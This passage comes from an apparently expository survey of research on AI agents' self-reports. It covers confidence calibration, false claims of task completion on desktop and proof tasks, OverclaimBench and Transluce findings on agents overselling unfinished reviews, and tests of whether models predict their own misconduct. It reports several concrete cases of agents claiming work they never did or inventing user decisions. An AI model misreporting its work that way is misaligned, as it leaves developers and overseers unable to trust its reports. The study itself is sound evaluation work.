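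The cut-offs were above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion, meaning that the models gave more weight to a possible loss than to an equal gain. But a model would behave the same way if it overstated its chances of success and had learned to discount them, for example by treating a task it rated at 80% as an even bet. The game cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

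The choice of exercises also limits what the game shows about self-knowledge. The original models had all succeeded or all failed on each exercise, so a model could do well by recognising exercises that are hard for language models in general. To test whether a model knows its own abilities, the game would need exercises that some models solve and others do not.

### Newer models on household and customer-service tasks

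The models in these programming experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *EmbodiedMonitor* tests eight more recent ones: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each attempted the same 100 tasks in a simulated home, ranging from waving to washing one's face and then eating bread. Before each run, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. After the run, it did the same for the requirements it believed it had met.

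The final reports were more accurate than the initial forecasts for all eight models, but confidence also rose, so most models remained overconfident. Expected calibration error for the final reports ranged from 9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Judgments of current progress became less accurate towards the end of the run, and confidence didn't fall enough to match. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence stayed between 96% and 97% throughout. In the later stages, the models overestimated task completion by about 11 to 22 percentage points.

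Many of the mistakes came from assuming that an action had worked, or had been the right one. In one run, an agent that was supposed to eat bread picked up and ate an aubergine, then reported with 96% confidence that it had eaten the bread. In another, the simulator made the agent drop its bread, and the agent concluded from its empty hand that it had finished eating, even though the bread was visible on the floor and its hunger reading had not changed.

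Such errors also affected forecasts of the final outcome. When an agent wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by an average of 31 points, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27. A supervisor might therefore see the forecast rise just after something had gone wrong.

Confidence still helped distinguish correct final reports from incorrect ones, with AUROC between 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.86 for GPT-6.1 Terra. These figures are higher than those for Kaddour's programming agents, but this does not show that newer models assess themselves more accurately. The household tasks varied from trivial to difficult, which makes it easier to be more confident in correct reports than in incorrect ones. The agents were also rating their confidence that a list was correct, and a list can correctly say that the agent failed.

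Comparing models on the same benchmark gives a clearer view of progress. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after each run, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes the scores separately for each agent. On the 26 τ-bench tasks without known grading errors, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a success rate of 60.3%, an ECE of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.57. For the later GPT-5.5, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5%, 0.11 and 0.72. (The leaderboard's calibration score is 1 minus ECE.)

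Much of the improvement in calibration may reflect better performance. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, GPT-5.2's average confidence was about 88% and GPT-5.5's was about 91%. An agent that always reports about 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its success rate approaches 90%, even if it gets no better at recognizing its own mistakes. This could help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found clearer progress in calibration than in discrimination.

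A model's settings can matter as much as its generation. *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an AUROC of 0.75 on the same 26 tasks for GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "xhigh", slightly above GPT-5.5's score. With so few tasks, small differences between agents mean little.

For the same agent on all 50 tasks, including those with grading errors, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports an ECE of 0.32 instead of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.62 instead of 0.75. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro may also have lowered the AUROC values Kaddour and colleagues measured.

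### Two computer-use agents and the claim "done"

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents' claims that they had completed tasks on a desktop computer. Both agents attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that includes editing spreadsheets and changing browser settings. The stronger agent used qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker used UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

| | qwen3.7-plus agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
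|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of success | 331 | 214 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Claim precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims of success were right more often than the weaker agent's, but they contained almost no information. The stronger agent solved 80.3% of tasks, and a claim of success raised the chance that it had solved a given task by less than half a percentage point. The weaker agent was wrong in more than half of its claims, yet a claim from it raised the chance of success from 31.3% to 44.9%.

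The stronger agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model, so its failure disclosure rate was zero. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six when the agent ran out of steps, and one when a content filter stopped it. The system did refuse 20 impossible tasks, but a separate stage did this before the agent started work.

The agent sometimes recognised that it was having difficulty. During one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported that it was done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. In 61 of the 64 false claims of success, the agent mentioned no obstacle.

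Claims also became less reliable as runs grew longer. Of those made within ten steps, 88% were right, compared with 41% of those made after more than fifty steps. Long runs are more likely to involve difficult tasks, so length probably isn't the cause of the errors. Length is still a useful warning sign, because a user can see it without knowing whether the run succeeded.

Two agents are too few to support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that greater capability had removed the agent's willingness to report trouble. The two differed in much more than capability, and the weaker agent's 142 declared failures may not all have been frank admissions. It used all 100 of its allowed steps on 147 tasks, and 147 of its runs ended without a claim of success. These are probably mostly the same runs, so the agent may often have reported failure only when it had no steps left.

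### Reports that were almost always correct

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for mathematical proofs. Its 341 tasks require an agent to write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The agent receives a formal statement and an ordinary textbook proof. It often has to define missing concepts and prove many smaller results before proving the main one. At the end, it files a report marked "solved" or "unsolved".

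The nine models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Each model ran once on each task, for a total of 3,069 runs. Of the 2,969 final reports recorded, 2,959 (99.66%) agreed with the independent grader. The other ten falsely claimed success, and no agent reported "unsolved" when its proof was correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash made four of the false claims, GPT-6 Astra made two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 made one each.

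Of the 3,069 runs, 1,369 (45%) failed, so always predicting success would have been right only 55% of the time. The agents therefore reported failure in many runs, unlike the qwen3.7-plus agent in the desktop experiment.

The 99.66% figure leaves out 100 runs with no recorded final report. Counting all of them as wrong gives

2,959 / 3,069 = 96.4%

Counting missing reports as errors mostly affects Claude Fable 5, which has 98 of them. All 243 of its recorded reports were correct, but its accuracy falls to 71.3% when the missing ones are included. Accuracy for the other eight models together is still 99.6%. Counting this way makes sense for a user who depends on receiving a report. It is less fair as a measure of self-knowledge, because the reports could be missing due to record-keeping rather than anything the model did.

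The result remains strong even under the least favourable treatment of the missing reports. If all 100 runs without a report were failures, the agents disclosed 1,259 of their 1,369 failures, or 92%. If all 100 were successes, the agents still made 1,600 correct claims of success and ten false ones, a claim precision of 99.4%.

Each run had a budget of $200, and if an agent reported "unsolved" after spending less than a tenth of it, the software normally rejected the report and told the agent to keep working. This happened in 835 runs, and in 118 of them the agent later produced a correct proof. The early reports in those 118 runs were not necessarily false, since the proof was still unfinished, but they were poor forecasts if the agent meant that it could not solve the task. The 99.66% figure applies only to final reports about finished work, so it provides little evidence about whether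 the same agents could have predicted their success beforehand.

### Whether a reliable checker explains the difference

The agents in *AutoformBench* could test pieces of a proof in Lean at any time and compile the whole submission before reporting. The final grader also used Lean, but it checked that the agent had not altered the statement or relied on forbidden assumptions, and it ran accepted proofs through a second checker. A proof could compile for the agent and still fail the grader, which may account for some of the ten false claims. In most cases, though, the result of the agent's last compilation was enough to predict the grader's decision.

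No other agents in these experiments had a check this close to the final grading.

| Experiment | Newest models tested | How the agent could check the work |
|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Reading the code without running it |
| Barkan and colleagues, multi-step tasks | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Running code, but not the hidden tests |
| *EmbodiedMonitor* | GPT-6.1 Terra and Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A camera image and a text description of the surroundings |
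| Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Looking up information, without access to the answers |
| Kumar and colleagues | qwen3.7-plus | Screenshots, and code for inspecting files |
| Arnal and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Lean, which the grader also used |

Differences between models can't easily account for this pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the worst calibrated of the eight models in its final reports on household tasks, but 340 of its 341 reports on proofs were correct. The contrast is large, even though the two experiments scored different kinds of report and may have used slightly different releases of the model. An agent also didn't need to be one of the strongest provers to report accurately. Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 150 tasks, the fewest of the nine models, but all 341 of its reports were correct.

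There is also evidence that the agents used the checker. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash three times each on 72 of the tasks, and in all 432 runs the agent compiled its work at least once. When they removed both ways of running Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4 tasks, down from 43 or 44, and Gemini solved 1, down from 36–38.

This experiment comes close to testing the explanation directly, but Arnal and colleagues give only the success rates without Lean, not the accuracy of the agents' reports. Accuracy alone would not have settled the matter, because an agent that solves only 4 of 72 tasks can be right 94% of the time by always reporting failure. A better test would ask agents to judge each proof in a mixture of correct and faulty ones, with Lean available for half of them. If accuracy dropped sharply without Lean, the checker would be the main cause of the accurate reports.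 High accuracy without it would mean that the models judge proofs well by themselves.

The checker is the best available explanation until someone runs such a test, though other features of the proof tasks may contribute. A Lean proof either passes or fails, which leaves little room for disagreement about what "solved" means, and much less than in the programming benchmarks, which have faulty tests.

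Most everyday work has no equivalent of Lean. If the agent repairing the billing program has just run the tests, its claim that they pass may deserve a good deal of trust, but its broader claim that it has fixed the program deserves only as much trust as the tests themselves. A developer can make the report more useful by asking exactly which check the agent ran and which requirements that check doesn't cover.

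## Checking a final report against the work done

In a final report, an agent claims that the task is done and describes its work, such as which files it read and which tests it ran. This description can be false even when the result is correct, so testers have to compare it with the log. If an agent falsely reports running tests, for example, a developer might skip them.

In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do financial work, an auditing agent similarly records two things separately for each claim in a response: whether the log supports it and whether it is true. If the audited agent states a company's revenue from memory and happens to be right, the claim is true but the log doesn't support it.

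### Matching statements to the log

The tester first splits the report into single statements that can be checked against the log, leaving out plans and openly uncertain remarks. For each statement, the tester finds the action that would make it true, reads that action's output and records a verdict. The billing agent's closing message, for example, contains three checkable statements.

| Statement | What the log shows | Verdict |
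|---|---|---|
| "I changed one function" | One edit, to the rounding function | Supported |
| "I ran all 212 tests" | One test command, which ran 38 tests | Contradicted |
| "I edited no other file" | No other edits | Supported, if the log is complete |
| (Nothing about old invoices) | A script to correct old invoices stopped with an error | Silent about a gap |

The gap in the last row is the hardest to find because the report contains no statement to check. The tester has to work out from the task and the log what the developer needed to know.

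The third row depends on the log recording every edit. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links each final claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. The software also keeps a copy of the full transcript, because the signals it receives during a session can miss some of the agent's tools. A language model decides which records belong together and which support a claim, so reviewers need to open the records themselves before relying on a link.

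When the record that would settle a question no longer exists, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving the verdict "undecidable" and naming the missing record. For example, if the output of the billing agent's test command is lost, the tester can't tell whether the tests passed and shouldn't count the agent's statement as false.

### Reviews that agents didn't finish

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, applied this kind of check to a single question: did the agent look at every file it had to review, and if not, did it say so? Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

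- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next round of work (519 documents)

In each task, the agent is asked to write a one-page brief and explain the scope of its review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Even the largest set fits within the context window of each proprietary model.

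Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' coding software, and four models with publicly available weights ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool the agent used, so a filename in a directory listing was not enough. This test is lenient because one line is enough to count a whole file. Only 19.3% of runs read every listed line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of those lines.

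For the incomplete runs, a language-model judge compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of untouched files.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Admitted that it had not | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
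| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims a complete review or doesn't disclose the gap, and 622 of the 774 reports (80.4%) were misleading. They asked the judge for eight verdicts on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of those runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only left out the gap. Both count as misleading, so these disagreements hardly affect the 80.4%.

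Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports are harder to classify. In the release check, GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them. The judge counted this as an omission.

Models rank differently depending on whether omissions are counted along with false claims. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 65.9% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 had no such omissions but made a false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports when both kinds were counted.

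Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, probably because they had read less. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects, but their readers, unlike readers of a false claim, knew that somebody still had to look at the remaining files.

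These rates don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because smaller and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Five tasks are also a small sample, even if each agent repeats them many times.

A log can show that a file reached the agent, but not that the agent checked it. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. A test of file coverage would not detect false claims like these.

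### What delegation changed

Many coding agents can start subagents, which each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs, requiring delegation in half and forbidding it in the rest. They counted a file as touched if the main agent or a subagent had seen any of its lines.

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
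| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 runs | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation improved the reviews and made users less likely to receive a misleading report. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to admit it, and the number of honest admissions fell from 66 to 12. Among incomplete reviews, the increase in the rate of misleading reports was statistically significant for the Claude models, and the rate for the GPT models was already close to 100% without delegation.

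One possible explanation is that the main agent lacks information about what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, according to which the model sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them. Another possible explanation is that delegation mostly removed the large, obvious gaps and left small ones that are easier to overlook. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either one is a reason for users to ask for the subagents' logs as well as the main agent's.

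### Reports from real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions. More than half came from SWE-chat, the public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also analysed, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

A language-model judge looked for what Transluce calls overselling, which means giving a reasonable user the impression that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. The judge examined every message to the user and counted a misleading claim even if the agent later corrected it. If an agent described the output of a background task, the judge had to check that the agent had read that output. An agent could avoid being marked as overselling by naming the specific thing it had not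 checked.

The judge called a case severe only if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live, or if the conduct was flagrant. Honest mistakes and unclear cases did not count as severe. In one severe case, an agent tried to ask its user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received only blank answers. It then wrote a document recording decisions the user never made. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it couldn't see without logging in.

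Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of its own sessions. The study's headline figure of around 2% therefore describes the SWE-chat sessions, and the rate for both sources together is about 1%. Including milder cases raises the rate to 34.7% for SWE-chat and 5.7% for Transluce's own sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured what share of an agent's logged actions its final message mentions. They broke each message into claims and matched each claim to at most one action. In the 5,115 sessions where they could do this, the final message mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

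They also tried to measure how often the claims were unsupported. Simple rules settled some cases, such as claims that named a file appearing in the log, and a language model judged most of the others. By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support. A human coder then judged 99 of the model's cases and agreed with it on only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model had accepted 67% of the claims, while the coder accepted 36%. For example, the coder rejected "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run them.

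Because of this failed check, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how often reports contain false statements. They suggest that 35.3% is a lower bound, since the model usually erred in the agent's favour. That may be right, but the model also rejected some claims that the coder accepted, and 99 cases are too few to establish the true rate. The figure of one action in eleven is less vulnerable, because a lenient model would match too many actions.

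Another of their findings needs more caution than they give it. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Some of this comes from how they measured it. If every planned step appears in the log in the same order, whatever matches the plan also matches the log, so the message can't resemble the plan more than the log. The correlation would therefore tend to be positive even if agents never described work they had only planned as finished.

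### Why 80% and 2% don't conflict

Part of the difference between OverclaimBench's 80.4% and Transluce's 1.8% comes from their different denominators. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 runs, writes a report of four statements for each, and leaves something unfinished in 100 of them. In 80 of those 100 runs, one statement in the report falsely hides the unfinished work, and every other statement is true. The agent has then misreported 80% of its unfinished runs, but only 2% of its 4,000 statements are false.

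| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished runs | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| All runs | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| All statements | 80 / 4,000 | 2% |

The agent behaves the same way in every row. The first rate describes an agent's behavior when it has something to admit, and the second is how often a user will receive a misleading report.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This percentage can't show how often reports are false, because it leaves out errors nobody noticed and work nobody objected to. The share has grown over time, but the overall rate of objections has fallen, so inaccurate reports haven't necessarily become more common.

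OverclaimBench found undisclosed gaps in 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs. Much of the difference between 54.6% and Transluce's 1.8% comes from the severity threshold. OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap, even a single unopened file, whereas Transluce's figure covers only severe cases. With milder cases included, the fairest comparison is between 54.6% of OverclaimBench runs and 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions.

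The tasks also differ. OverclaimBench consists of long reviews that are tempting to stop early, while many everyday requests are short enough for the agent to finish, so there is no unfinished work to misreport. Transluce's much lower rate for its own sessions suggests that the kind of work, or how people supervise it, can greatly affect the rate. The models differ too. More than three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the Claude models in OverclaimBench.

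Finally, the two studies don't detect omissions equally well. The OverclaimBench judge receives a list of the files that the agent didn't touch. Transluce's judge had to search the whole session for any gap, and Transluce reports that omissions were difficult to spot. Without omissions, OverclaimBench's rate would be 35.9% of all runs, which is very close to the 34.7% for SWE-chat, but the match is probably a coincidence because the tasks and models are so different.

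### When a short summary is misleading

A summary that mentions one action in eleven can still be honest. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 7% of a 59-action session. The claim "I updated all twelve invoice templates" would count as mentioning one edit and omitting the other eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

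They also compared the last message of a session with the log of the whole session. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, which include most of SWE-chat, developers using Claude Code typically sent five messages. An agent that had already reported its earlier work had no reason to repeat it all at the end. Many of the unmentioned actions were probably searches and file reads that the developer didn't need to hear about.

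How much the final message left out was only weakly related to whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. In sessions where this happened, the message omitted about 1.6 percentage points more of the log, after adjusting for factors such as session length.

An omission misleads when it would change what the reader does next. The developer needs to know that the script for old invoices failed, but not that the billing agent opened the same file four times. By this standard, OverclaimBench reasonably counts silence about unread files as misleading, because the prompt asked the agents to describe the scope of their reviews. Readers who think a one-page brief needn't list every unread file can use the stricter measure, under which 52.8% of incomplete reviews contained an outright false claim.

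Lack of space is a weak excuse in either case. In one of its honest proof reviews, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, then described 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

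## Checking that a behavioural self-prediction is about the model itself

A log can show what an agent did in one run, but not whether the agent knows how it tends to behave. Suppose a model predicts that it would rarely give in to a user who wrongly disputes its answer, and tests show that it gives in 5% of the time. The prediction is correct, but if most assistants give in about as rarely, the model may only have described assistants in general. If so, it would make the same prediction even after training had made it unusually easy to sway, when its developers would most need a warning.

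*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a small case of this problem. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. This looked like introspection, but later tests showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence. When researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

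### Four controls

Blandfort and Pawar looked for self-knowledge by comparing each model's predictions about itself with predictions that didn't require self-knowledge. In the simplest comparison, they kept the information the same and changed only the subject of the question, asking in how many of 100 situations either "you" or "capable AI agents in general" would take an action. If a model has self-knowledge specific to itself, its answers about "you" should match its own behaviour better.

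However, a tie between the two versions is not conclusive, because a model with self-knowledge might predict its own response and then attribute it to agents in general, doing equally well on both. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also scored each model's answers against the behaviour of every other model. If model A's answers reflect self-knowledge, they might have a correlation of 0.6 with A's behaviour and 0.3 with B's. If they reflect only how assistants usually behave, the two correlations should be about the same. This test does not depend on whose behaviour A was trying to predict.

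Even if A's answers fit A best, that wouldn't prove that A had examined itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over this point. Some researchers argue that models are better at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. A developer who only wants accurate forecasts can ignore the dispute, because the forecasts would be specific to the model either way.

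In another control, the tester averages the other models' answers about themselves and checks how well the average predicts the behaviour of the model under test. This is a strict test because errors partly cancel in an average. The average of ten models' answers can be more accurate than the tested model's own answer, even if that answer reflects a little self-knowledge.

The last control doesn't involve asking anything. The tester measures how the other models behave in each situation and uses their average rate as the prediction. Self-predictions don't have to beat this, since it relies on real measurements that may not exist for a new situation. Its main use is to show how much there is for a model to know about itself. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the other models' average, and let *c* be the noise ceiling. Then

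self-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, the share is 0.56, so the other models' behaviour leaves 56% of the reliable variation unexplained. This is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could add, because some of that variation may be impossible for any model to report. Where the share is close to zero, a failed self-prediction is only weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge.

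### Results on nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar tested twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model showed a certain behaviour across situations, such as different exam subjects or customer requests, and compared fifteen ways of predicting those rates. These are the average correlations on the held-out test.

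| Information used | Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| | The model, weighing two conflicting values | 0.09 |
| | The model, comparing two situations | 0.22 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| | Other models, about themselves | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
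| | Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same examples | 0.28 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, shown the record as one text | 0.30 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| | The model, comparing two sets of items | 0.22 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Trial runs in invented scenarios | The model's behaviour in them | 0.14 |
| Trial runs in scenarios based on the test items | The model's behaviour in them | 0.11 |
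| Other models' measured rates | Their average | 0.53 |

A model that read the exact items did noticeably better than one given only a description. But it did no better when asked about itself than when asked about agents in general (difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage from asking about "you" is probably very small.

The models' answers also fitted other models almost as well as themselves. With the exact items, the average correlation was 0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. (In the development data, the advantage had seemed to come mainly from two evaluations, but that pattern disappeared on the held-out test.)

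Reading its own record didn't give a model any special insight either. Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same examples, though it may just be a better forecaster than some of the models. To rule out this explanation, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for the other models' records.

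In another development test, the researchers asked these six models about one another by name. The other five were all better than Llama 3.3 at predicting which exam subjects it would find difficult. Their correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.50, while Llama 3.3's was 0.07.

Results differ widely between evaluations, which the averages don't show. In the next table, all predictions outside the last column used the exact test items, but on tasks with many steps the model saw only the opening situation.

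| Behaviour measured | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating demographic groups differently (DiscrimEval) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure (PropensityBench) | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Dropping a correct answer when a user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
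| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Making a booking change that airline policy forbids (τ²) | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human (τ²) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in a staged scenario | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

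The generic question's small lead comes from PropensityBench, where models asked about themselves mostly denied that they would misbehave. Without that evaluation, the simple average is 0.26 for both questions.

On exam questions, the self-specific share was only about 0.04, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. The two airline evaluations had much higher shares, roughly 0.97 and 0.69, so there was more for a model to know about itself. In those evaluations, correlations were about 0.20 higher for questions about "you" than for questions about agents in general. This gap is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did, or better. Each correlation also covers only seven situations, so chance could have a large effect. DiscrimEval is a better test, with a share of 0.76 and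 33 comparisons per model, and there the two kinds of question predicted behaviour equally well.

One result could reflect a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, self-predictions made with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this came from DiscrimEval and the evaluation in which users dispute correct answers. But the model might instead have detected something in an item that affects assistants in general and that the average of this particular group doesn't capture.

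Direct self-reports from the three frontier models were not clearly more accurate than those from smaller models. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them, the frontier models did 0.02 better, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a real improvement. Finetuning a model on its own record produced narrow gains, but it also changed the behaviour the model had to predict.

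If developers can't test a new model in some situation but have already tested similar models there, those measurements will usually be a better guide than the new model's self-report. If no model has been tested in that situation, developers can run the new model in invented scenarios instead, but this takes a lot of compute and mostly worked poorly. The exception was the blackmail evaluation, where invented scenarios reached a correlation of 0.56, the best result of any method.

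### An example: giving in to a user who is wrong

One example of these comparisons is the evaluation of disputed answers, which uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The model answers a question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 how often it would give in when questioned on one subject, then how often a capable AI assistant would. It answered 0% both times. Llama 3.3 also gave 0% for itself in every other subject, so its self-reports couldn't show where it was most likely to give in.

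When Llama 3.3 saw the exact questions, the correlation between its predicted and measured rates rose to 0.20. The other models' average rates had a higher correlation with Llama 3.3's measured rates, 0.37, without using any of its self-predictions. Some subjects evidently make assistants in general more likely to give in, and Llama 3.3 shared part of that pattern.

A few models rated themselves most resistant in the subjects where they gave in most. A tester could get useful predictions by reversing these models' answers, but would first have to measure the behaviour to find out which models' answers to reverse.

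### The flattering bias

Asking about "you" did consistently make the answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, models given only a description gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower on average than for agents in general. With the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, models given only a description rated themselves 7 points higher than agents in general.

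The two questions seem to get different kinds of answers. When asked what it would do, a model often states a rule, such as "I would not", and gives a rate of zero. The same model is more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general. In development tests with descriptions only, 72% of individual answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about agents in general.

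Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted less misconduct when the prompt made the misconduct more obvious. When the prompt gave no details of the test, the model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time on average. When told explicitly that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0%.

On PropensityBench, every model gave nearly the same flat denial when it had only a description. The denial was correct for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, which never used the forbidden tool in the test. The models that did use it did so about 42% of the time on average. A developer could not have told from these denials which models to believe. Correct denials don't raise the correlations, because a model that never misbehaves has no riskier and safer situations to rank.

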